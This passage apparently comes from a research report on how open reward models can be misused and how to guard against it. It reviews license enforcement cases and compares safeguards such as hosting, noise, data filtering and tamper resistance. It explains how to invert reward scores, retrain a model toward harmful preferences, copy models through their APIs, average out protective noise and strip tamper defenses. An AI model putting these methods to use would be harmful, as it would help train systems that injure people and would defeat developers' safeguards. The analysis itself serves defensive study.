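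Meta's acceptable use policy banned military uses. The researchers had disclosed their use of Llama in a published paper, so nobody had to trace the model back to it. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and against its policy, and played down the importance of one outdated model. Meta is not known to have taken legal action.

A lawsuit would have achieved little, because an American court cannot easily make a Chinese military institute delete a file, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to try. The license therefore had no practical effect, even though its terms covered the use and the breach was public. A reward model's developer would face the same problem if a foreign government used the model's scores to train a harmful policy.

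Within days of the report, Meta made an exception to the same ban, announcing that US national security agencies and their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. American contractors presumably wanted permission before using the model for defense work, whereas the Chinese researchers had used it without permission.

### Removals by hosting sites

Hosting sites have acted against abusive models more often than licensors have, usually under the sites' own rules. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Its creator, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, had used it to write thousands of new posts there. He had built it from GPT-J, whose Apache 2.0 license had no behavioral-use clause to enforce.

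In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, which many users had used to make sexual images. Several popular image models that people adapt on Civitai carry RAIL terms, but the site was responding to payment companies and new laws rather than to a licensor. In July, 404 Media reported that users had copied about 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face.

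A host can remove a file without proving who owns the copyright or what the uploader intended, so complaining to the host is the quickest response to a tampered reward model, whatever license the original carries. The 5,000 copies also show how easily people can repost a banned file elsewhere.

### Two disputes over credit

Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two disputes in March 2026 over the use of Chinese open models. The maker of the coding tool Cursor released a feature built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT license file.

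Both complaints were about attribution, and neither is known to have led to a lawsuit. They resemble the copyleft cases because, in each, a known company had put the copied work in a public product and could fix the problem by adding a notice. Nobody accused either company of a harmful use.

### Lawsuits that did not need a license

Governments and companies have taken several people to court for misusing AI, and none of the actions in the table depended on an open model's license.

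| Misuse and who acted | Law used | Result | Why a model license was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used stolen keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI service, which buyers used to make abusive images. Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024. | Mainly federal laws on hacking, bypassing technical locks, trademarks and racketeering | Microsoft won an order to seize a website and named four defendants in February 2025. | Microsoft ran the service, so the defendants had entered its computers without permission. |
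| Websites made fake nude pictures of real people. San Francisco's city attorney sued in August 2024. | California's unfair competition law, based on breaches of laws against such images | By June 2025, ten sites had closed or blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. | A public official can act against an unlawful business whatever software it runs. |
| A company repeatedly advertised a "nudify" app on Facebook and Instagram. Meta sued in Hong Kong in June 2025. | Meta's rules for advertisers | No known judgment | The company had accepted Meta's advertising terms. |
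| A Wisconsin man allegedly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Federal prosecutors charged him in May 2024. | Criminal obscenity law | In February 2025, a judge dismissed the charge of private possession but let the others proceed. | The alleged acts are crimes whatever tool someone uses. |

The Wisconsin prosecution is the most telling because Stable Diffusion's license forbids exploiting minors. If the charges are true, the defendant broke a behavioral-use clause, but the license played no part in finding or charging him. Instagram reported the images, and the police searched his computers. A licensor could not have ordered such a search.

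Microsoft and Meta also had advantages that a reward model's developer lacks. Microsoft could examine its own service's records, and Meta could see the advertisements and close the accounts.

Plaintiffs who can sue under a license often add other claims. Fastcase accused Alexi of breach of contract, and also of misappropriating trade secrets and violating the federal trademark statute, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). A public reward model cannot be a trade secret, so its developer would have fewer claims to add.

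Private training of a harmful policy may break none of these laws. A license that forbids it could in principle fill that gap, but only if someone noticed the training.

### Whether the terms deter anyone

A license could still prevent harm without any court cases if the threat of a lawsuit were enough to deter misuse. Roughly, a company will avoid a restricted model if the chance of enforcement times the resulting loss is greater than the cost of using an alternative.

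Suppose a company's lawyers put the chance of enforcement at 1 percent and the loss from having to withdraw a product at $2 million. The expected cost of violating the license is $20,000, so the company will switch to a permissively licensed reward model if it can test and install one for $5,000. For a pseudonymous person with $10,000 to lose and a 0.1 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $10.

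The figures are invented, but they show how much weaker the threat is for the person more likely to do harm. A company that plans something harmful can also choose a permissively licensed reward model, such as one of Skywork's Qwen-based ones, so the license changes which reward model it uses but not what it trains.

The lawyer Kate Downing, among others, objects that use restrictions burden people who comply but don't stop malicious users. The captioning example supports this objection. A charity that builds tools for blind people would read the clause and drop the model, even if it had tested the captions carefully and warned its users about mistakes. Someone who wanted to use the same model to stalk a person would ignore the license.

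Contractor and colleagues could answer that the clause is aimed at well-meaning users, who may not know where the model fails. That is a fair defense of clauses about unsafe but innocent uses, but it helps little with reward models. Apart from rare bugs like the one at OpenAI, nobody reverses the scores or flips a thousand labels to favor harmful answers by accident.

There is also an objection of principle from the Free Software Foundation, which said in January 2025 that the Llama 3.1 license gives the licensor powers that only elected lawmakers should have, as Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* reports. This objection is strongest against long lists of prohibited uses, many of them lawful, and weaker against a narrow ban on training models to injure people, which few voters would oppose.

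Use restrictions seem to influence some decisions. Willison (2025) wrote that Llama's license was "just limiting enough" to make developers choose a competitor. The Allen Institute for AI replaced the restrictive license on its Dolma data set with a permissive one. According to McDuff and colleagues, this allowed it to release the models trained on that data under Apache 2.0. In both cases the terms mattered because they hindered ordinary work.

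There are a few signs that these licenses work as intended. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, the French government's center of expertise for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". The contractors who waited for Meta's permission may be another example. But many software projects in Jewitt and colleagues' study dropped such terms, which suggests that few developers read them closely.

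None of this measures whether a behavioral-use clause has ever stopped a harmful use. A direct test would compare how often people misuse similar models with and without the clause. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be difficult. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking", and the developers who add a clause may be those whose models are easiest to misuse.

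## Technical safeguards for reward models

A technical safeguard works without a court or a cooperative user, so it could in principle stop people who would ignore a license. A developer can control who gets the reward model, limit what it learns, or train it to resist harmful retraining. Access control can hinder both score inversion and preference inversion, but only while the weights stay private. After release, a developer can at best make preference inversion more difficult. Score inversion is harder to prevent because it takes place outside the model.

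### Gated downloads and vetted researchers

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe several options between an online-only service and a public download, including access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Their example is the language model GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners first tested in controlled settings. Other users then got access through an online service, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete.

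A reward model's developer could follow the same order. Before release, testers could check which answers score lowest and repeat Puri and Prakash's retraining experiment. If harmful answers scored lower than merely bad ones, the developer would know that reversing the scores was a serious risk. Such tests are rare even for language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by deliberately retraining it to be harmful.

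Some developers release a model's weights only to recipients they have approved. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Destructing Models* that this is cheap, because the developer vets each recipient once and does not have to run the model for them. But every recipient then holds a full copy. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and 92 percent with 500. Meta's first LLaMA model, which was released this way, leaked within weeks.

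Henderson and colleagues also note that access control works only if every developer of a comparable model adopts it. Reward models already fail this condition, since anyone can download Skywork's Qwen-based models under Apache 2.0. A developer who restricts access to a new reward model therefore withholds only its improvements over the open ones.

Vetting access delays honest users and keeps some out, but it still allows research that needs the weights. Puri and Prakash, for example, could not have measured the angles inside the Skywork models from scores alone.

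### A hosted scoring service

A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer scores over the internet. This prevents the usual form of preference inversion, because the caller has no weights to retrain. Score inversion remains as easy as before, because the caller can multiply each returned score by minus one.

Changing the format of the reply does not help, because a dishonest trainer can use any feedback that identifies the better answer for an honest trainer to find the worse one. If the service returns a ranking, the caller can reverse it, and if it picks the better of two answers, the caller can train toward the other.

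Callers must send a hosted reward model every answer they want scored, so the host can log the answers, limit how many it scores, and close accounts. It can act on a suspicion within minutes, without proving who owns the weights or what the caller agreed to, whereas a license can only forbid the misuse and give the developer grounds to complain later.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models. In some of these, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it would "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning." Anthropic says it used data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers.

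In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counts 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts in all. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. If they are accurate, hosting let Anthropic see and trace what happened, but bans had limited effect because new accounts replaced the banned ones, and a single reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A company can keep replacing accounts more easily than a lone person training a model to harass people.

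Anthropic was looking for people who copied Claude's abilities, not for people who reversed its grades. A host could look for score inversion by tracking whether a customer's scores rise or fall. In the earlier toy case with β at 1, the starting model's answers average 1.6 points. Normal training raises the average to 2.0, while reversed training lowers it to −1.6. An account whose scores steadily fall would be worth investigating.

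This alarm is derived from the formula and still needs to be tested in practice. A safety team that deliberately trains a badly behaved model for research would set it off, and a careful person misusing the reward model could hide the trend among other requests.

Limiting how many answers a customer can score each day is a blunter safeguard, because it slows honest customers as much as harmful ones. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled answers to train one policy, and scoring that many would take 200 days at 10,000 a day. The host would probably need to vet large customers and give them higher limits.

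Hosting has other drawbacks for honest users. They must send their text to another company, depend on its service for the whole training run, and trust it not to change the model halfway through. A small research group may also be unable to afford the servers.

Some designs fall between hosting and release. A developer can split a model so that part of it runs on the user's computer and the rest on a server, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues consider these methods immature. In small models, outsiders can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data work only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 600 million. A user who receives usable scores from either kind of system can also still reverse them.

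### Copying a reward model from its scores

A caller who collects enough scores can use them to train a copy of the reward model. The host's logs and limits don't cover the copy, and the caller can retrain it to prefer harmful answers.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated this kind of copying on services from Amazon and a smaller company, BigML. The simplest models can be copied by solving equations. A model that computes its score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b has three unknown numbers, which can be found with three well-chosen queries. Copying was less effective but still worked to some extent when the service returned only a category instead of a confidence score. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) extended the work to classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model. Copying often succeeded, and extra queries soon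 added little to the copy's accuracy.

A modern reward model has too many weights for anyone to solve for them, so a copier would train another model to imitate its scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured how well this works for multiple-choice questions and how much a host can hinder it by adding random noise. They copied a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights that answered 72.0 percent of test questions correctly. The researchers collected its scores for the possible answers to 12,042 other questions and trained three smaller models on those scores.

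| Size of the copy | Accuracy before copying | After copying clean scores | After copying noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion weights | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

With the strongest noise tested (last column), the original's accuracy fell to 53.1 percent, and the two larger copies gained nothing from the scores. But a legitimate user who received the same noisy scores would also lose about a quarter of the model's accuracy, so Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only for accounts that already look suspicious.

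Noise also protects less if someone can average it out. In a test with image classifiers, a copy trained on one noisy reply per image reached 50.0 percent accuracy. Training on the average of sixteen replies raised this to 60.4 percent, almost the same as with clean scores. The host can stop people from averaging out the noise by simply repeating a query if it always adds the same noise to the same input, which held the copy at 50.3 percent. Wang and colleagues still describe the method as making copying harder, not preventing it.

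Adding noise to a reward model's scores hinders a misuser who reverses them no more than it hinders other users. Suppose two answers' true scores differ by 1.5 points and the host adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each. The better answer still scores higher with probability Φ(1.5 / (√2 × σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is 86 percent if σ is 1 and 64 percent if σ is 3. If a misuser reverses the noisy scores, the worse answer gets the higher reward with the same probability.

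None of these experiments copied a reward model, and it is hard to say how many queries that would take. A reward model returns one number for each answer, which gives a copier less information than a set of scores for several options. But scoring 16 answers to one prompt gives the order of 120 pairs. Someone who only wants a reward model to invert can download an open one, so copying is mainly a concern when the hosted model is much better than the open ones.

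### Limiting what the model knows

A reward model that cannot distinguish harmful answers from merely poor ones would be less precise for harmful training. It would also be worse for safety training, as an example with β = 1 shows.

Suppose a starting model answers an ordinary question soundly 80 percent of the time, poorly but harmlessly 10 percent of the time, and harmfully 10 percent of the time. A reward model that distinguishes harmful answers from merely poor ones scores the three answers 2, −2 and −6. A reward model that doesn't make this distinction scores both bad answers −2. Suppose also that the starting model refuses a dangerous request half the time and fulfills it half the time. The first reward model scores the refusal 4 points above the harmful answer. The second treats the refusal as an unhelpful reply and gives both the same score.

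| Reward model | Harmful answers to the ordinary question after reversed training | Harmful answers to the dangerous request after normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Separates harmful from poor answers by 4 points | 98% | 2% |
| Scores them alike | 47% | 50% |

The less discerning model roughly halves what a misuser gets from reversal, but training with it does not make an honest developer's policy any better at refusing the dangerous request. Both effects follow from the policy formula, in which normal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by e^(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Reversed training divides the odds by the same factor, so any gap that helps an honest developer helps a misuser equally.

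A developer could reduce this trade-off by giving nonsense an even lower score. In the first toy case, gibberish scored −6 and a misuser could raise the harmful answer to at most 84 percent. If gibberish scored −10, the maximum would fall to 55 percent, with β near 1.43, because the reversed training would produce more gibberish. Honest users would hardly notice, since normal training already makes gibberish extremely rare. But this is only a calculation from a toy case, and the lower score would barely affect a misuser who could exclude nonsense some other way.

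There seems to be no direct evidence on the trade-off in real reward models. Christian and colleagues did not test whether the small Llama-based model that gave its lowest scores to stray code was also worse for safety training.

#### Filtering the training data

Researchers have better evidence on removing dangerous material from a language model's training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses, since users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. According to Casper and colleagues, models trained without material on certain scientific subjects, such as biological threats, have withstood thousands of steps of harmful retraining. O'Brien, who led one of the main studies behind this finding, is also an author of the review. The filter in that study increased the computation needed for training by less than 1 percent, but it also removed many harmless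 documents.

The method seems to work for whole fields of science but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity, which limits its value for reward models. The harmful answers in Puri and Prakash's experiment concerned everyday matters such as a child's fever or a household budget. Removing medicine from the training data would leave a reward model unable to judge medical answers.

O'Brien's filtered language model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the information. This weakness could be worse in a reward model, because it always reads the answer it scores, which can contain some of the knowledge that filtering removed. Most reward model developers also start from another company's base model and cannot choose the data it was trained on.

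Even for a company that controls its own data, filtering may remove less than hoped. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Medical advice probably has the same problem, because judging a good answer and recognizing a dangerous one require the same knowledge.

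#### Withholding the safety scorer

A more practical option is to filter the comparisons used to train the reward model rather than the base model's data. A developer could publish a reward model trained only on mathematics and programming, for example, and offer a separate safety scorer as a hosted service. Training a model on the published model's reversed scores would mostly teach it to make mathematical errors and write broken code. Honest users would need the hosted service for safety scores, with all the drawbacks of hosting.

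This would not stop someone from retraining the published model on harmful preferences. Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 preference pairs to retrain their models this way, although those models had already learned to tell safe answers from harmful ones. It is unclear whether a model without that training would need more.

### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance has to work against an opponent who already has the weights. Henderson and colleagues proposed an early version called a self-destructing model. It was meant to stay useful for permitted tasks but be no easier to adapt to a harmful task than a model with random weights.

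Their method builds a simulated misuser into the training. Each round has three parts.

1. The procedure copies the current model and retrains the copy on the harmful task for a few steps.
2. It measures the copy's loss on that task after each step. A high loss means the retraining is failing.
3. It adjusts the original model to reduce

 loss on the permitted task − average loss of the retrained copies on the harmful task.

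Over many rounds, the procedure searches for weights from which ordinary retraining makes little progress on the harmful task.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small version of BERT with short professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying the person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender after the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they". The simulated misuser took only 16 steps per round, while the real test allowed up to 1,000 steps and 50 attempts to find the best settings. Even then, the protected model was about as hard to adapt to the blocked task as a model with random weights, and it still identified professions well. A simpler method without the simulated retraining gave no protection.

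This was a promising result for one task on a tiny model, with few examples available to the misuser. Henderson and colleagues also had to address a problem that matters a great deal for reward models. When a task has only two possible answers, training a model to fail at it can produce a model that always gives the wrong answer, and anyone can then recover the right one by flipping the output. They therefore added a correction so that a reversed classifier would not count as blocked.

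If a reward model picks the safer of two answers 97 percent of the time, anyone who reverses its scores can use them to pick the more harmful answer 97 percent of the time. The reversed scores are useless only when the model does no better than chance, which would also make it useless for safety.

#### Why it cannot stop score inversion

An honest trainer uses the reward model's score, r, while someone inverting the scores uses −r. The model's weights and internal computations are the same in both cases.

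Tamper resistance affects what happens when someone changes a model's weights, but score inversion leaves the weights unchanged. Even a reward model that resisted every kind of retraining would still return r, which the user could then negate in their own code. Better tamper resistance therefore cannot prevent score inversion, and any change that made −r useless would also make r useless.

#### How much retraining recent defenses withstand

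Tamper resistance could still hinder preference inversion, because inversion changes the weights. The results on tamper resistance so far come from chat models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests.

Developers of these defenses often report that they withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the defenses, the best last only several hundred training steps. Filtered models withstand thousands of steps, but running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The training data could be harder to get than the computing time, though how much harder is unclear.

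Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Every model could be tampered with, and the highest compliance score for each was above 0.74. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

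The most effective of the five defenses, called TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering, much as Henderson and colleagues did. It lowered the worst result for one Llama model by 0.12. But before any tampering, the defended model answered only about 18 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer would be very unlikely to publish a reward model that had lost so much of its ability.

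Some defenses did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the retraining to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data, and tuned two defenses for it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model again scored at least 0.82. These defenses might therefore protect a company that accidentally retrains a model on slightly contaminated data, but they offer very little protection against someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

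Such a person could easily carry out preference inversion. Puri and Prakash's retraining took 63 steps. If a reward model needed 600 steps to retrain, the job would take about ten times longer, so a ten-minute run would become roughly an hour and a half. That might deter someone who was merely curious. Steps are also an inexact measure, since the number of examples per step varies and a small model needs much less computing for each step.

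Nobody seems to have tested any of these defenses on a reward model, and there is reason to expect them to work less well there. The protected model in Henderson and colleagues' experiment didn't need any information about gender, whereas a safety scorer must be able to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Harmful retraining also uses the same questions and answers as ordinary safety training, with only the labels swapped. A defense would have to let the model learn from these pairs with the original labels but not with the swapped ones. Even if it succeeded, a misuser could still reverse the model's scores.

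### Safeguards for steerable reward models

Hong and colleagues' reward model needs separate treatment because a user can direct it toward harm just by supplying examples. They recommend that the provider restrict access to unsafe examples, monitor for misuse, and enforce rules that apply regardless of the examples, such as a safety filter or a refusal to follow certain preferences. They did not test any of these safeguards.

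All three safeguards would work only on a hosted model. Users of a downloaded copy write their own examples, run the model without monitoring, and can switch off any filter that runs alongside it. Casper and colleagues make the same point about external filters on open models in general.

A host could fairly easily check the examples by running each pair through an ordinary safety scorer and counting how often the caller's preferred answer is the more harmful one. If that happened in 60 of 64 examples, the host could refuse the request. The check would also block some honest users, such as researchers who want to detect harmful answers. It would miss a caller who supplied good examples and then reversed the returned scores.

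A fixed safety filter has a similar weakness. If the host gives every harmful answer a very low score, a caller who reverses the scores gets a strong reward signal for harmful answers. Refusing to score harmful answers is only slightly better, since the caller can still identify them from the refusals. But refusing does hide which of them the model would score lowest, and it leaves a record that the host can act on.

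The surest safeguard against steering is a conventional reward model. When Hong and colleagues gave two conventional models 64 examples of the same kind, without any further training, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2 to 67.8 percent for one model and from 68.2 to 64.9 percent for the other. The steerable model reached 70.8 percent with 64 examples, only 0.6 points above the first conventional model with none. A developer who needs only one fixed standard therefore loses little accuracy by choosing a conventional model, although anyone who wants to adapt to many users' preferences would lose the main benefit of the steerable model.

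### The safeguards compared

In the table, "after release" means after a misuser has obtained the weights.

| Safeguard | Route it hinders | Measured strength | Cost to legitimate users | Works after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download or vetted access | Both kinds of inversion, for people without access | Not measured; LLaMA leaked within weeks | Delay, and exclusion of some users | No |
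| Hosted scoring service | Preference inversion; score inversion only if the host notices it | Anthropic reports tracing three copying campaigns, but new accounts replaced banned ones | Loss of privacy and independence; no research on the weights | No |
| Noise in hosted scores | Copying, and so preference inversion of a copy | Two of three language-model copies gained nothing; averaging 16 replies nearly undid the noise for images | About a quarter of accuracy at the strongest setting | No |
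| Filtering the base model's data | Mainly preference inversion, in whole scientific fields | Thousands of retraining steps in language models; not effective for toxicity | Weaker judgment of answers in the filtered field | Yes, within those limits |
| Publishing a reward model without safety comparisons | Score inversion aimed at harm; perhaps preference inversion | Not measured | Safety scores available only from a host | Partly |
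| Tamper-resistant training | Preference inversion | At best several hundred steps in independent tests on chat models; untested on reward models | General-knowledge score down from 45% to 18% with TAR | Partly; no effect on score inversion |
| Checks on examples and fixed safety rules | Steering by example | Not tested | Some legitimate requests refused | No |
| Conventional instead of steerable design | Steering by example | Up to 64 examples gave no consistent gain in accuracy | No adapting to new preferences without retraining | Yes |
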